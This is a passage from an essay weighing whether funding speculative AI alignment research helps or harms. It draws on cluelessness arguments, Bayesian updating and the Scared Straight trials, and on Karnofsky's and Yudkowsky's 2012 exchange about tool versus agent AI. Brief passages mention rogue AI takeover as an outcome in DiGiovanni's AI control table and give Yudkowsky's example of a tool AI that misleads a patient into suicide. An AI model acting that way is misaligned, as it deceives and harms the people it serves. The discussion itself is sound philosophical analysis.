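Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have ranked it highly based on fairly good data about how many deaths the nets prevent among children under five. But saving a child's life also affects how many people there will be. The child may later have children, and lower child mortality changes how many children other parents choose to have. These effects on population could be larger than the benefit to the child, and they could be good or bad, since people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. She also cites Emily Clough's concern that when outsiders pay for clinics, governments may provide less healthcare and citizens may stop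 demanding it.

Greaves argues that having reasons on both sides does not make the evidence symmetric. The evidence is symmetric when moving a hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh and keeping it still might set off the same hurricane in the same way. The cases for overpopulation and underpopulation rest on different facts, and someone could learn more about either without learning anything about the other. No plausible principle requires a person to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

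Greaves is much less sure what follows from this. She explores the idea that a clueless person should have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and that which act has the higher expected value depends on which member of the set is used. She allows that a sceptic may be right to answer that a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it. She also points out that decisions about going to war, taking a job or having children satisfy the same three conditions. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, so either donors worry too much about bednets or the conditions don't fully explain what troubles them.

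### Which kind alignment research presents

CORAL's effects on who sits next to whom on a train are a case of simple cluelessness, but its main routes to help and harm are not. A donor can check this by trying to write the counterpart stories. In one harmful story, she funds the project, and a company trusts the resulting proof too much and releases a system it would otherwise have held back. In the counterpart, she refuses, and her refusal leads a company to trust a proof too much. She could invent a chain of events that ends this way, perhaps one in which a careless rival hires the same mathematician, but it has more steps than the original, and she has no reason to think it equally likely. She therefore can't appeal to indifference to set *b* equal to *h*.

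The project clearly meets Greaves's first two conditions, since its main routes to help and to harm are both systematic. The third condition needs more argument, because people often weigh conflicting reasons without difficulty. For example, a vaccine prevents a disease and occasionally causes a severe allergic reaction. Doctors can say which effect matters more, even though the mechanisms are quite different, because they have counted cases of both.

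Nobody has measured the benefit or the harm of speculative alignment research, so a donor to CORAL is in a harder position than a donor to a bednet charity. The bednet donor starts with a measured benefit and asks whether speculative effects might outweigh it, whereas CORAL's benefit is as speculative as its harm. The lack of measurements doesn't prove that the two can't be compared, though. Showing that would require a reason to think that any attempt to weigh them would be arbitrary.

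### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni offered such a reason in a series of posts in 2025. He argues that people are uncertain about the outcomes they can imagine and unaware of many others. Some outcomes have never occurred to anyone. Others are known only through vague descriptions, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which covers many futures of very different value. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill had illustrated the worry with a medieval Christian who wants to benefit the distant future. He might try to spread his religion, perhaps by force, because he has never thought of the benefits of science.

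DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a summary with the same main title as Greaves's paper, sets out the argument's three premises. The argument concerns impartial altruism, which counts the welfare of everyone affected, everywhere and at all times.

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, a person needs some basis for expecting that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
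2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no basis for expecting that value to be higher, lower or equal.
3. Her understanding of any pair of acts is that coarse.

If so, nobody would have an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any act to any other. DiGiovanni doesn't think this makes every choice pointless, since people can still care about honesty or compassion for other reasons.

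The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which DiGiovanni defends partly by considering how people come across new possibilities. An advocate for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be able to suffer, might learn that her campaign could help a misaligned AI take over by winning it human sympathy. She should then think somewhat less of the campaign. Whether she should also expect the possibilities she hasn't thought of to be worse than she had assumed, and by how much, depends on whether people tend to discover the bad possibilities or the good ones first. What she reads, whom she talks to and what she finds interesting all affect the answer, and she has no good way of measuring their influence.

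His worked example concerns AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-term future into four outcomes: rogue AI takes permanent control, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. He then guesses a range for how much AI control work would change the probability of each outcome, and a range for how good each outcome would be. The table shows two of his calculations, which use the same changes in probability. Values are on an arbitrary scale.

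| Future | Change in probability | Value in case A | Contribution | Value in case B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

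The cases differ only in how good a future under benevolent humans would be. The work does good in expectation if that future is worth 2.0, but does harm if it is worth 0.2, because it then replaces rogue AI with something worth less. Both values are within DiGiovanni's range. He defends the low one by suggesting that humans might be unusually stubborn about philosophy and never discover what is really valuable.

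In another pair of calculations, the values stay fixed and the effect of the work changes. The net value is +0.0005 if control research lowers the chance of rogue AI by half a percentage point, and −0.0045 if it raises that chance by half a point, with the added probability taken from the "anything else" futures. DiGiovanni thinks both figures are reasonable and choosing between them would be arbitrary.

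These two pairs raise separate doubts, and only the doubt about whether the research makes a takeover more or less likely matters to everybody. A donor who cares about the 8 billion people alive now has little reason to think that a takeover that kills most of them might be better than the alternative, so she can ignore the comparison in the table. DiGiovanni's range for the effect of control work on the chance of a rogue AI future runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1 point. This is roughly a range for *b* − *h*, and it includes both signs.

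The ranges are his own guesses, so the example shows how a sign can become indeterminate but doesn't establish that it has. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that it has. They argued in 2021 that every probability assignment in any reasonable set would imply that efforts to reduce AI risk save more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire. Someone could accept Greaves and MacAskill's claim and remain unsure about CORAL, because the claim is about work on AI risk in general.

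### Why indeterminate differs from zero

Someone who says that *b* equals *h* and someone who says that nobody can compare them might both decline to say that a project helps, but they would respond differently to a small additional benefit. If two options are exactly equal in value, adding anything good to one makes it better, whereas if the comparison is indeterminate, a small addition usually doesn't settle it. For example, a person with no idea whether a project will save thousands of lives or cause thousands of deaths still won't know after learning that it will also save a hundred.

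For the base example, where *m* is 5 in a million, the table compares three views of *s*, the good share of that chance. It then adds a separate benefit of 100 lives, perhaps from a medical use of CORAL's mathematics.

| View of *s* | Net expected lives | With 100 lives added |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.6 | −4,000 to 8,000 | −3,900 to 8,100 |
| Anywhere from 0.51 to 0.6 | 800 to 8,000 | 900 to 8,100 |

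If *s* is exactly one half, the extra benefit makes the expected value positive. If *s* could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.6, the benefit would have to exceed 4,000 lives to make the expected value positive across the whole range. Neither a modest cost nor larger stakes would settle the sign.

Reporting the midpoint, 2,000 lives, would again assume more than the donor knows. The range describes what her evidence leaves unsettled. It doesn't imply that *s* has a true value that is equally likely to be anywhere within it.

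The last row shows that an imprecise estimate can still have a definite sign. The donor doesn't know whether the project saves 800 lives or 8,000, but she knows that it helps. The sign is unsettled only if the range crosses one half. DiGiovanni's conclusion is therefore sturdier than strict cancellation in one respect, because it doesn't need an exact balance that the next piece of evidence would upset. But evidence that raised the bottom of the range from 0.45 to 0.51 would defeat it.

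### Whether a best guess is good enough

DiGiovanni's critics had a chance to reply in August 2026, during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

Richard Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, accepts that it can be extremely hard to tell which act is best, but denies that this makes a judgment unreasonable. In his view, DiGiovanni confuses the question of how someone should choose a probability with the question of which probability her evidence supports. The second question might have a precise answer even if no one can describe a method for finding it. He compares cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world, which philosophers can't refute to the sceptic's satisfaction but reasonably reject. He is more confident that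 starting a nuclear war would be bad, all things considered, than that DiGiovanni's premises are all true.

A commenter on the essay asked Chappell why anyone should trust him over an "Anti-Richard" who judges that a nuclear war would be good on balance, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. Chappell answered that one could ask the same about any philosophical dispute, and that the only option is to examine the claims and judge. The commenter replied that experience has tested some judgments. For example, people who thought they could safely jump off cliffs died, which gives us reason to trust those who think otherwise. No similar process has weeded out bad judgments about the consequences of nuclear war over all of time.

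The commenter's point applies strongly to CORAL. Two informed donors might put *s* at 0.45 and 0.6, and neither could show a record of getting such estimates right. Chappell's distinction still matters, because one of them might be reading the evidence better than the other, but a correct figure, if one exists, doesn't help someone who can't tell which it is.

Chappell also argues that long-run effects about which we know nothing are "silent", so we should act on the reasons we can see. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and ignorance about the distant future doesn't change that. He admits that the argument is less straightforward when people can see several considerations but don't know how to weigh them, which makes the answer a judgment call. CORAL is such a case. He also proposes that acts which look good in the short run are more likely than not to turn out well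 in the long run. This may help justify the bednet donor's choice, but a mathematical research project has little short-run value from which to predict its long-run effects.

Other critics say that unknown effects should cancel, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to MacAskill and Nate Soares, and answers that discovering a new consequence should change what one expects of the undiscovered ones, so the balance would not stay exact. A commenter on his summary drew the opposite conclusion, that if new information shows which way the estimates were biased, people should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the information suggests corrections in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear. His argument defeats exact cancellation, but it doesn't show that the remaining uncertainty is wide enough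 to leave the sign of the expected value unsettled, and whether it is depends on the particular project.

Gregory Lewis defends best guesses more modestly, arguing that they are at least slightly better than chance. The evidence for this comes mainly from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. DiGiovanni replies that those successes involve fairly familiar processes over a few years, and that no one has scored a forecast of an act's total consequences. He adds that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. The forecasting record is some reason to trust a careful guess about *s*, but it doesn't show how much the donor should trust it. A figure such as 0.53 is so close to one half that a small bias could account for the difference.

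The underlying disagreement appears in the comments on Toby Tremlett's *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026). One reader couldn't see what was wrong with a number that merely felt arbitrary, since every belief ultimately rests on something a person can't justify further. DiGiovanni answered that a probability for a complicated event isn't one of those basic beliefs, so it needs a reason. He objected to choosing one figure over its neighbours with no reason at all. When the reader said that people must choose anyway, he replied that having to act is no evidence for any particular number.

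### Whether the difference is one of degree

The same reader argued that precise estimates work well in the short term and that no principled line separates short-term decisions from long-term ones. DiGiovanni's summary attributes a similar objection to Richard Ngo, that people aren't clueless about everyday choices such as what to have for lunch, even though they are unaware of some consequences of nearly everything they do.

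DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. He thinks people should hold imprecise probabilities about almost everything, but that the imprecision rarely affects everyday choices. Someone who has eaten thousands of sandwiches and knows enough about food can be sure that the next one almost certainly won't kill her. Her estimate is imprecise, but every reasonable version of it favours eating. An estimate is too coarse to guide a choice when the answer depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details. In the base example, that happens when the range for *s* includes values on both sides of one half.

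In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler (2026) objects that it is unclear where this line falls. DiGiovanni puts every decision about the impartial good beyond it, but Buhler thinks at least some contrived decisions fall short of it. If Buhler is right, the conclusion can't hold for every pair of acts, and each project needs its own assessment. The distinction between simple and complex cluelessness may blur too. Even stopping for the old lady gives a little evidence about the future, since she might tell her grandchildren and encourage them to be kind. Almost any act has some lopsided effects like this, so simple cluelessness is probably an idealisation. It works when those effects are too weak to matter, but it doesn't fit CORAL, whose lopsided effects are the reason for discussing it.

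A vague boundary also creates a problem for the rule that one act is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every probability in the set. Suppose the range for *s* runs from 0.501 to 0.6, so the project has positive expected value on every estimate. If someone adds an estimate of 0.499, the sign becomes indeterminate, although the range has barely changed. This is a serious difficulty because DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of such ranges are somewhat arbitrary.

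Magnus Vinding pressed this point in one of the winning essays, which the judges describe in Will Aldred's *Results* (2026). He would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of support. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the base example, the project's range runs from minus 4,000 to plus 8,000, and doing nothing is worth exactly zero. The midpoints differ by 2,000 and the half-widths add up to 6,000, so the project has a score of one third in its favour. Adding the stray estimate to the other range would hardly change its score. But the formula still relies on the ends of the range, and one judge thought these were too fuzzy in practice to give even a graded answer.

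Another essay, by Elliott Thornley, uses DiGiovanni's framework to argue that some preferences are justified. If one estimate makes a research project worth 8,000 lives and a campaign against it worth minus 4,000, and a second estimate reverses the figures, then neither option beats doing nothing, which is worth zero, on both estimates. Tossing a coin to choose between them does, because it is worth 2,000 lives on each. So DiGiovanni's claim that no impartial preference is ever justified may be too strong. But the coin toss gets its value from combining the two options, so this result doesn't show whether the project itself helps or harms.

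Aldred reports that the competition drew 76 essays and that the winning entries didn't significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and another, Jesse Clifton, had collaborated with him on related work, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument withstood the essays' criticism.

### Real examples of changed signs

Much of the case for severe unawareness is historical. If people who tried to improve the long-term future kept discovering that their efforts did harm, today's efforts might have similar undiscovered flaws. During the forum event, Ben West asked DiGiovanni for the clearest example of people who were confident that something was good, learned of a new consideration, and became confident that it was bad.

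DiGiovanni gave the example of the campaign to persuade people to eat less beef. People who give up beef often eat more chicken or fish, and because these animals are much smaller, many more of them suffer for the same amount of meat. He also thought West's standard was too strict. Someone can be very unsure about a project and still judge it good on balance, so a discovery that reverses her judgment is evidence that the judgment was fragile. His example for AI was early publicity about the dangers of very advanced systems. Its supporters apparently thought it did good, but it may have encouraged people to found companies to build those systems.

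West wasn't persuaded by either example. He remembered people discussing the replacement of large animals with small ones when he first joined the movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and at a conference in 2015 someone had told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, did net harm for this reason. West concluded that people had misjudged the size of a risk they already knew about. In his experience, effective altruists had spent the past decade mostly refining old arguments and had rarely found entirely new ones. DiGiovanni replied that people had been only vaguely aware of these risks, and had given them too little weight because they didn't know the specific ways they could come about.

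Overlooking a harm and underestimating it can both turn a project's apparent benefit into a loss, but which mistake people make affects how much they can hope to learn about the project's sign. If they mostly misjudge risks they can already name, better estimates of those risks could narrow the range of plausible outcomes, but years of study might not narrow it if the danger lies in possibilities no one has imagined. West's examples support the view that people in the recent past mostly misjudged risks they could name, though another participant in the discussion thought ten or twenty years was far too short a test. Chinese alchemists, for example, discovered gunpowder while looking for an elixir of life and could hardly have foreseen its role in modern war.

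West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, gives a more general account of why new arguments change people's minds. Often a person already has the relevant facts but hasn't worked out what they imply together, and the argument shows her. Her earlier estimate was therefore provisional, like a half-finished sum, and there was no need to call it indeterminate. Two people can both put *s* at 0.55, one after five minutes' thought and the other after five years. The first estimate is more fragile, which is a good reason to keep thinking.

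DiGiovanni would answer that more inquiry also has remote consequences, so the argument applies to it too. He also doubts that further work would resolve the comparison. He is probably right about some questions and wrong about others. A donor could find out in an afternoon whether CORAL publishes its algorithms, and the answer might rule out the most pessimistic values of *s*. But she cannot calculate today how a company will treat a proof about a system that nobody has designed.

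## The view that directed effort and evidence favour the research

A donor who can't predict how a company will respond to a future proof may still think CORAL is more likely to help than to harm, because its researchers are trying to help. Kosoy and Appel could have worked on many mathematical problems and chose this one because they saw how it might make AI safer. If their judgment is even slightly better than chance, *s* is above one half before the donor looks at any other evidence.

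Researchers can also watch for harm and change course. Suppose that without monitoring, the project would have a 3 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and the same chance of averting one. If they notice and stop half of the harmful developments, perhaps by keeping an algorithm private, *h* falls to 1.5 in a million while *b* stays the same. Then *s* is two thirds, and the project saves 12,000 lives in expectation. The researchers don't need to know in advance how the project will turn out, as long as they abandon more of the bad developments than the good ones.

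Supporters can add that the researchers understand the route to success better than any route to harm. They are working on the steps to success and can look for another way if one fails. Nobody at CORAL is trying to cause a catastrophe, so harm requires a mistake that nobody catches. People are usually more likely to produce an outcome they are working towards than one that depends on accidents.

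This is a good argument, but it works better against some routes to harm than others. Nobody is trying to make a company trust a proof too much, but many companies are trying to make AI more capable and would welcome a better learning algorithm wherever it came from. That route to harm also has directed effort behind it, and far more money, although how much safety research has contributed to capabilities is a separate question. The scope for correction is also limited because the group can't take back an algorithm that others have copied, so watching for harm only helps if the warning comes before publication.

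### Kokotajlo on cancelling out

Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his forecasts of AI progress, discussed cancellation in a series of forum posts, *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018). He asked whether our reasons for refusing Pascal's mugger are also reasons to give up on long shots such as preventing human extinction. His mugger claims to be a traveller from another dimension who needs $5 to save 10^10^10^10 lives.

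Kokotajlo points out that the mugger's story requires, among other things, that other dimensions exist, that people can cross between them, and that all those lives depend on whether one traveller gets $5. He then tells a rival story in which the money goes to the Against Malaria Foundation. It saves a child who grows up to discover a way into other dimensions, where the same number of people need rescuing. Both stories require a long string of unlikely events, and he thinks the second is arguably more probable. The mugger therefore hasn't given anyone a reason to prefer his offer to the charity.

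Kokotajlo thinks that AI safety research passes this test. He uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as his example because its work was arguably the most speculative of the mainstream projects aimed at the long-term future. A child saved from malaria might grow up to prevent human extinction, but he argues that this would take a longer chain of unlikely events than if people already working on the problem prevented it. The malaria charity therefore has a smaller chance of averting extinction than MIRI does.

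This answers the claim that the good outcome is just as likely if the money goes elsewhere, but not the claim that *b* equals *h*. Hiller and Hasan use the first kind of cancellation when they point out that Pascal might receive his reward for refusing to pay. Suppose that a grant to MIRI has a 3 in a million chance of preventing extinction, and the same grant to the malaria charity has a 3 in a billion chance. A sceptic can accept both figures and reply that MIRI is also about a thousand times more likely than the charity to cause extinction, since a bad idea about AI can do damage in fewer steps than a bednet can. Working directly on a problem shortens both chains of events, which increases *m* but leaves *s* open. A commenter on the series similarly complained that arguments about mugging typically assume, without justification, that there are no negative outcomes.

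Kokotajlo also compares MIRI's research with voting and wearing a seat belt, which most people consider sensible even though a single vote, or a seat belt on a single journey, is very unlikely to make the difference. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the chances are too small to bother with. But it does not settle the value of *s*, because alignment research has no equivalent of the crash statistics showing that seat belts save more people than they kill.

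Kokotajlo discusses cancellation again in the series, as one of seven possible solutions to a harder problem. He argues that as someone considers stranger and stranger consequences of an act, the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the running total of expected value swings between hugely positive and hugely negative and never settles. Under the cancellation solution, the strange consequences of different acts cancel, and people can choose by looking at the more likely ones. Kokotajlo thinks it is difficult to show that they do cancel. With 10^10^10^10 lives at stake, they would have to cancel completely, because even a minute difference in probability would outweigh everything else. He prefers to set a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be.

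CORAL's stakes are small by comparison, so a sceptic could defeat the case for funding it without showing that *b* and *h* are equal. The sceptic would only need to show that *b* exceeds *h* by less than the 1.25 in 100 million needed to justify the grant.

### How evidence breaks a tie

The donor therefore needs evidence about *s* itself. Suppose she begins with even odds, so *s* is one half. She then learns that the group has a written policy of holding back dangerous results. She guesses that 60% of projects that would help have such a policy, compared with 40% of those that would do harm, so the evidence is 1.5 times likelier if the project helps. Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply her odds by that ratio:

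*s* / (1 − *s*) = 1 × 1.5

The odds are now 3 to 2 that the research helps, so *s* is 0.6. With *m* at 5 in a million and 8 billion lives at stake, the net value before cost is 40,000 × (2*s* − 1), or 8,000 lives. The table shows the effect of evidence of other strengths, starting from even odds each time.

| Evidence | *s* | Net expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times likelier if the project helps | 0.75 | 20,000 |
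| 1.5 times likelier if it helps | 0.60 | 8,000 |
| About 1.04 times likelier if it helps | 0.51 | 800 |
| Equally likely either way | 0.50 | 0 |
| About 1.04 times likelier if it harms | 0.49 | −800 |
| 1.5 times likelier if it harms | 0.40 | −8,000 |

A split of 51 to 49 is still worth 800 lives, eight times what the health charity would have saved with the same money. CORAL beats the charity whenever *s* is above 0.50125. An advocate can fairly call this a low bar for careful people who are trying to help.

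However, equally slight evidence can reverse the result. Suppose the donor has reached an *s* of 0.51 and then hears that a former member of the group now builds agents for a careless company. If she considers this 1.5 times as likely for a harmful project as for a beneficial one, *s* falls to 0.41, and an expected gain of 800 lives becomes an expected loss of about 7,200. Further news might reverse the sign again. Nobody can judge such ratios to within a few per cent, so an estimate this close to one half is too fragile to justify a large grant.

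Stronger evidence makes the result more stable. If the donor had started with *s* at 0.75, the news about the former member would have lowered it only to two thirds. She could also combine several weak pieces of evidence, provided they are independent. Two facts that are each 1.5 times likelier if the project helps would together raise *s* from one half to 0.69. But if two mathematicians both praise CORAL because they read the same favourable essay, she shouldn't count their praise twice.

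### Well-meant programmes that did harm

Good intentions are also evidence about *s*, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often people who mean to help do harm instead. Nobody has counted how often this happens in attempts to prevent AI catastrophes, but criminologists have run trials of many programmes meant to keep young people out of trouble.

One of these programmes was Scared Straight. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten visiting teenagers out of crime with aggressive talks about life in prison, often including exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, but it included no comparison with similar teenagers who had not gone. More than 30 jurisdictions across the United States soon copied the programme.

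*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine trials of prison visits from 1967 to 1992, with 946 young people in total. In eight trials, the researchers said they randomly assigned participants to a programme or to a control group that received nothing. In the ninth, they alternated between the two. Seven trials had usable figures on how many people in each group reoffended.

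| Trial | Young people assigned | Reoffended, programme | Reoffended, control | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan reformatory tours, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 |
| Michigan JOLT, 1979 | 227 | – | – | 1.05 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 36–39% | 28% | 1.48 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 |

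The odds ratio is the odds of reoffending in the programme group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure above 1 means participants were more likely to reoffend. The Texas range covers two versions of the prison visit, one with counselling and one without. For JOLT, the review gives average offence rates of 0.69 for participants and 0.47 for the control group instead of percentages.

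Only the New Jersey trial and the earlier Michigan trial were statistically significant on their own, but all seven ratios are above 1. If the visits had no effect and each trial's ratio was equally likely to fall above or below 1, all seven would fall above 1 about once in 128 attempts. Petrosino and colleagues calculated a combined ratio of 1.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 2.32. At that ratio, if 30% of a group would have reoffended without a visit, about 41% would reoffend after one.

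Some of the trials had serious flaws. In New Jersey, three of the eleven agencies that referred children did not assign them correctly. The JOLT researchers left out many people who never turned up. In the Cochrane Library's version of the review, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, the same team repeated the analysis without each of these trials in turn and then without both. The combined ratio ranged from 1.47 to 1.96, and the confidence interval stayed above 1 every time.

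*Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) later combined 13 studies of 1,536 young people and found no significant effect overall. It included programmes in which former prisoners visit schools, studies that did not assign people at random, and outcomes such as attitudes to crime, which improved. The earlier, narrower review is the better guide to whether prison visits lead to more offending. But its trials were small and are now decades old, so the harm it found is likely but not certain.

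The people involved had badly misjudged the programmes. In the New Jersey trial, 89% of the children who received nothing committed no new offence in six months, so the 94% reported in the film over three months could easily have occurred without a prison visit. In Illinois, surveys of participants, parents and teachers found unanimous support for the programme, but its participants later had slightly more contact with the police. In California, participants did better than the control group on all eight measures of attitude, yet police arrested more of them.

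The programmes' history also counts against the idea that people reliably correct course. Michigan's corrections department obtained its alarming result in 1967, eight years before the New Jersey programme began, but gave the finding little attention in its report. In 2003, a year after the first edition of the Petrosino review, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up prison tours for students at risk of committing crimes. The original film's producer later made the series *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the highest-rated show in its channel's history.

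Scared Straight isn't typical of programmes for young offenders, though. Pappas and Dent (2021), in *The 40-year debate*, combined 48 meta-analyses and systematic reviews and found that such programmes reduce reoffending on average. The correlation between taking part and reoffending was −0.09. If half of the young people took part and half of the whole group reoffended, about 45% of participants would reoffend, compared with about 55% of the others. Reports of outright harm also seem uncommon. Researchers identified 22 harmful effects across 15 Campbell Collaboration reviews of crime prevention, which covered 574 studies.

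Choosing programmes on early evidence doesn't guarantee that they work. *Letting Work What Works* (Meulen, Koning and colleagues, 2025) examined programmes that the Netherlands Youth Institute had certified as showing "initial indications" of effectiveness. Across ten studies, the average benefit was small but statistically significant, although social skills training and two kinds of family therapy seemed ineffective.

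A donor who knows only that a youth programme is well meant can reasonably start above even odds. She has less reason to do so for CORAL, because alignment researchers have never seen the catastrophe they are trying to prevent, whereas people who design youth programmes can meet young offenders and find out within months whether they have offended again. She also can't get a value for *s* from the crime figures. An average benefit doesn't show what share of the programmes that had any effect were helpful, and many of the 574 studies may have found no effect.

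### What evidence a speculative theory can supply

CORAL can specify how it might help, which lets the donor question each step. But Scared Straight's supporters also had a clear mechanism in mind. They thought a realistic picture of prison would deter teenagers from crime. The donor can also describe CORAL's routes to harm in about as much detail. A mechanism should raise *s* only if its steps are more believable than the steps towards harm.

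Small-scale tests can mislead in a different way. Suppose the group builds a simple learning agent and the theory correctly predicts how it behaves. The theory then looks more likely to help a company find a fatal flaw, but its algorithms also look more likely to work well enough for a careless developer to want them. The result raises *m* and may leave *s* unchanged.

The donor would learn more from a test of how people use such research. For example, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same software with the same hidden faults, and tell one group that a mathematician had proved it safe under certain assumptions. If the two groups found the same number of faults, the donor would have some reason to lower *h* without changing *b*. If the engineers who knew about the proof found fewer, she should raise *h*. The experiment wouldn't show how a company would behave with far more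 money at stake, but it would give her some evidence for her estimate.

She could also ask experts for forecasts, but these are useful only if the experts would have judged a harmful project differently. The people who understand CORAL's mathematics best may be those who already thought it was worth learning. If such a person would endorse 90% of helpful projects and 80% of harmful ones, an endorsement is only 1.125 times likelier when the project helps. It raises *s* from one half to 0.53, which is worth about 2,400 lives. The unanimous approval in Illinois may have been worthless as evidence if parents and teachers would have approved of almost any programme that took the children's behaviour seriously. An endorsement from someone who usually opposes such projects would be stronger evidence, and so are doubts from a supporter of AI safety like Karnofsky.

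No project can show a record of averting AI catastrophes, but the donor can look at its record on smaller matters. She can find out who has used the group's earlier results, what they used them for, and where its former members work now. She can also ask whether the researchers have ever withheld a theorem or abandoned a promising idea because it looked dangerous. If so, that is some evidence that they would do it again. Researchers who have never done this may not have needed to, or they may have failed to notice when they needed to.

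## The view that alignment research is more likely to harm than help

An outsider who looks closely at a research group can also come to believe that the group is making catastrophe more likely. Karnofsky reached this view of MIRI in 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. The institute hoped to build a superhuman AI whose goals suited humanity, or to develop a "Friendliness theory" that others could use to build one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky predicted that such a theory would most likely be irrelevant, but that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would increase that risk. In effect, he claimed that *m* is small and *s* is well below one half.

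### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant. He thought specialised software might transform the world before anyone built a general AI, which would make earlier theories useless. Or developers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were much the same task. He could see no way to judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, except by how well it helped people.

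Karnofsky's argument that the theory would do harm starts from a distinction between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same kind of calculation but then carries out the best plan itself. Karnofsky thought a tool would be much safer because it has no aim of its own that it could advance by tricking the user. Researchers could also use a very capable tool to test goals before giving them to an agent.

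Karnofsky also argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched on an AI backed by a formal safety argument that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. The argument might be flawed, and even a well-specified goal could lead to disaster if the AI misunderstood the world in a way that nobody noticed until it had made large changes.

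Neither point shows that the theory does harm unless the theory changes what developers build. As an invented example, suppose a powerful tool has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent built with the theory has a 90% chance, and an agent built without it has a 99% chance. The theory raises the risk by 70 percentage points if it persuades a developer to build an agent instead of a tool, but lowers it by 9 points if the developer would have built an agent anyway.

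Karnofsky therefore needed to show that people would mostly build tools if the institute left them alone. His evidence was that practically all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be made to. Some people told him that developers would build agents regardless, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down to use a safety theory. But that would only make the theory useless to such developers, not harmful.

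### The institute's reply and Karnofsky's change of mind

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky (2012) then answered the argument about tools on the institute's behalf in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He pointed out that plenty of software acts without human approval. Cars apply stability control without the driver's permission, and high-frequency trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds. He said people notice the programs that offer suggestions because those are the ones they deal with.

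Yudkowsky also doubted that tools would be as safe as they sound. A tool has to choose what to tell its user, and its choice affects what the user does. In an example from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, because it predicts that he will then kill himself, which ends the disease at no cost. Asking for an explanation wouldn't always expose a bad plan, because the full explanation can be too long for anyone to read. For a chess computer's move, it is a tree of billions of possible move sequences.

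Yudkowsky added that designing a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as designing a safe agent, since both need an accurate model of the world and of what the user wants. If so, the institute's work would be useful even if AIs were built as tools. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrelevance, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's point that untested designs tend to fail, and Yudkowsky's own examples suggest that the point applies to tools as well.

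Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this, as he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He explained why in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he had co-founded. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they knew of a strong objection, which he guessed was the distinction between tools and agents. He then met more people in the field and found that most of them were uninterested in the subject but had no particular reason to dismiss it. He also saw no AI researcher raise the distinction in response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made arguments similar to the institute's.

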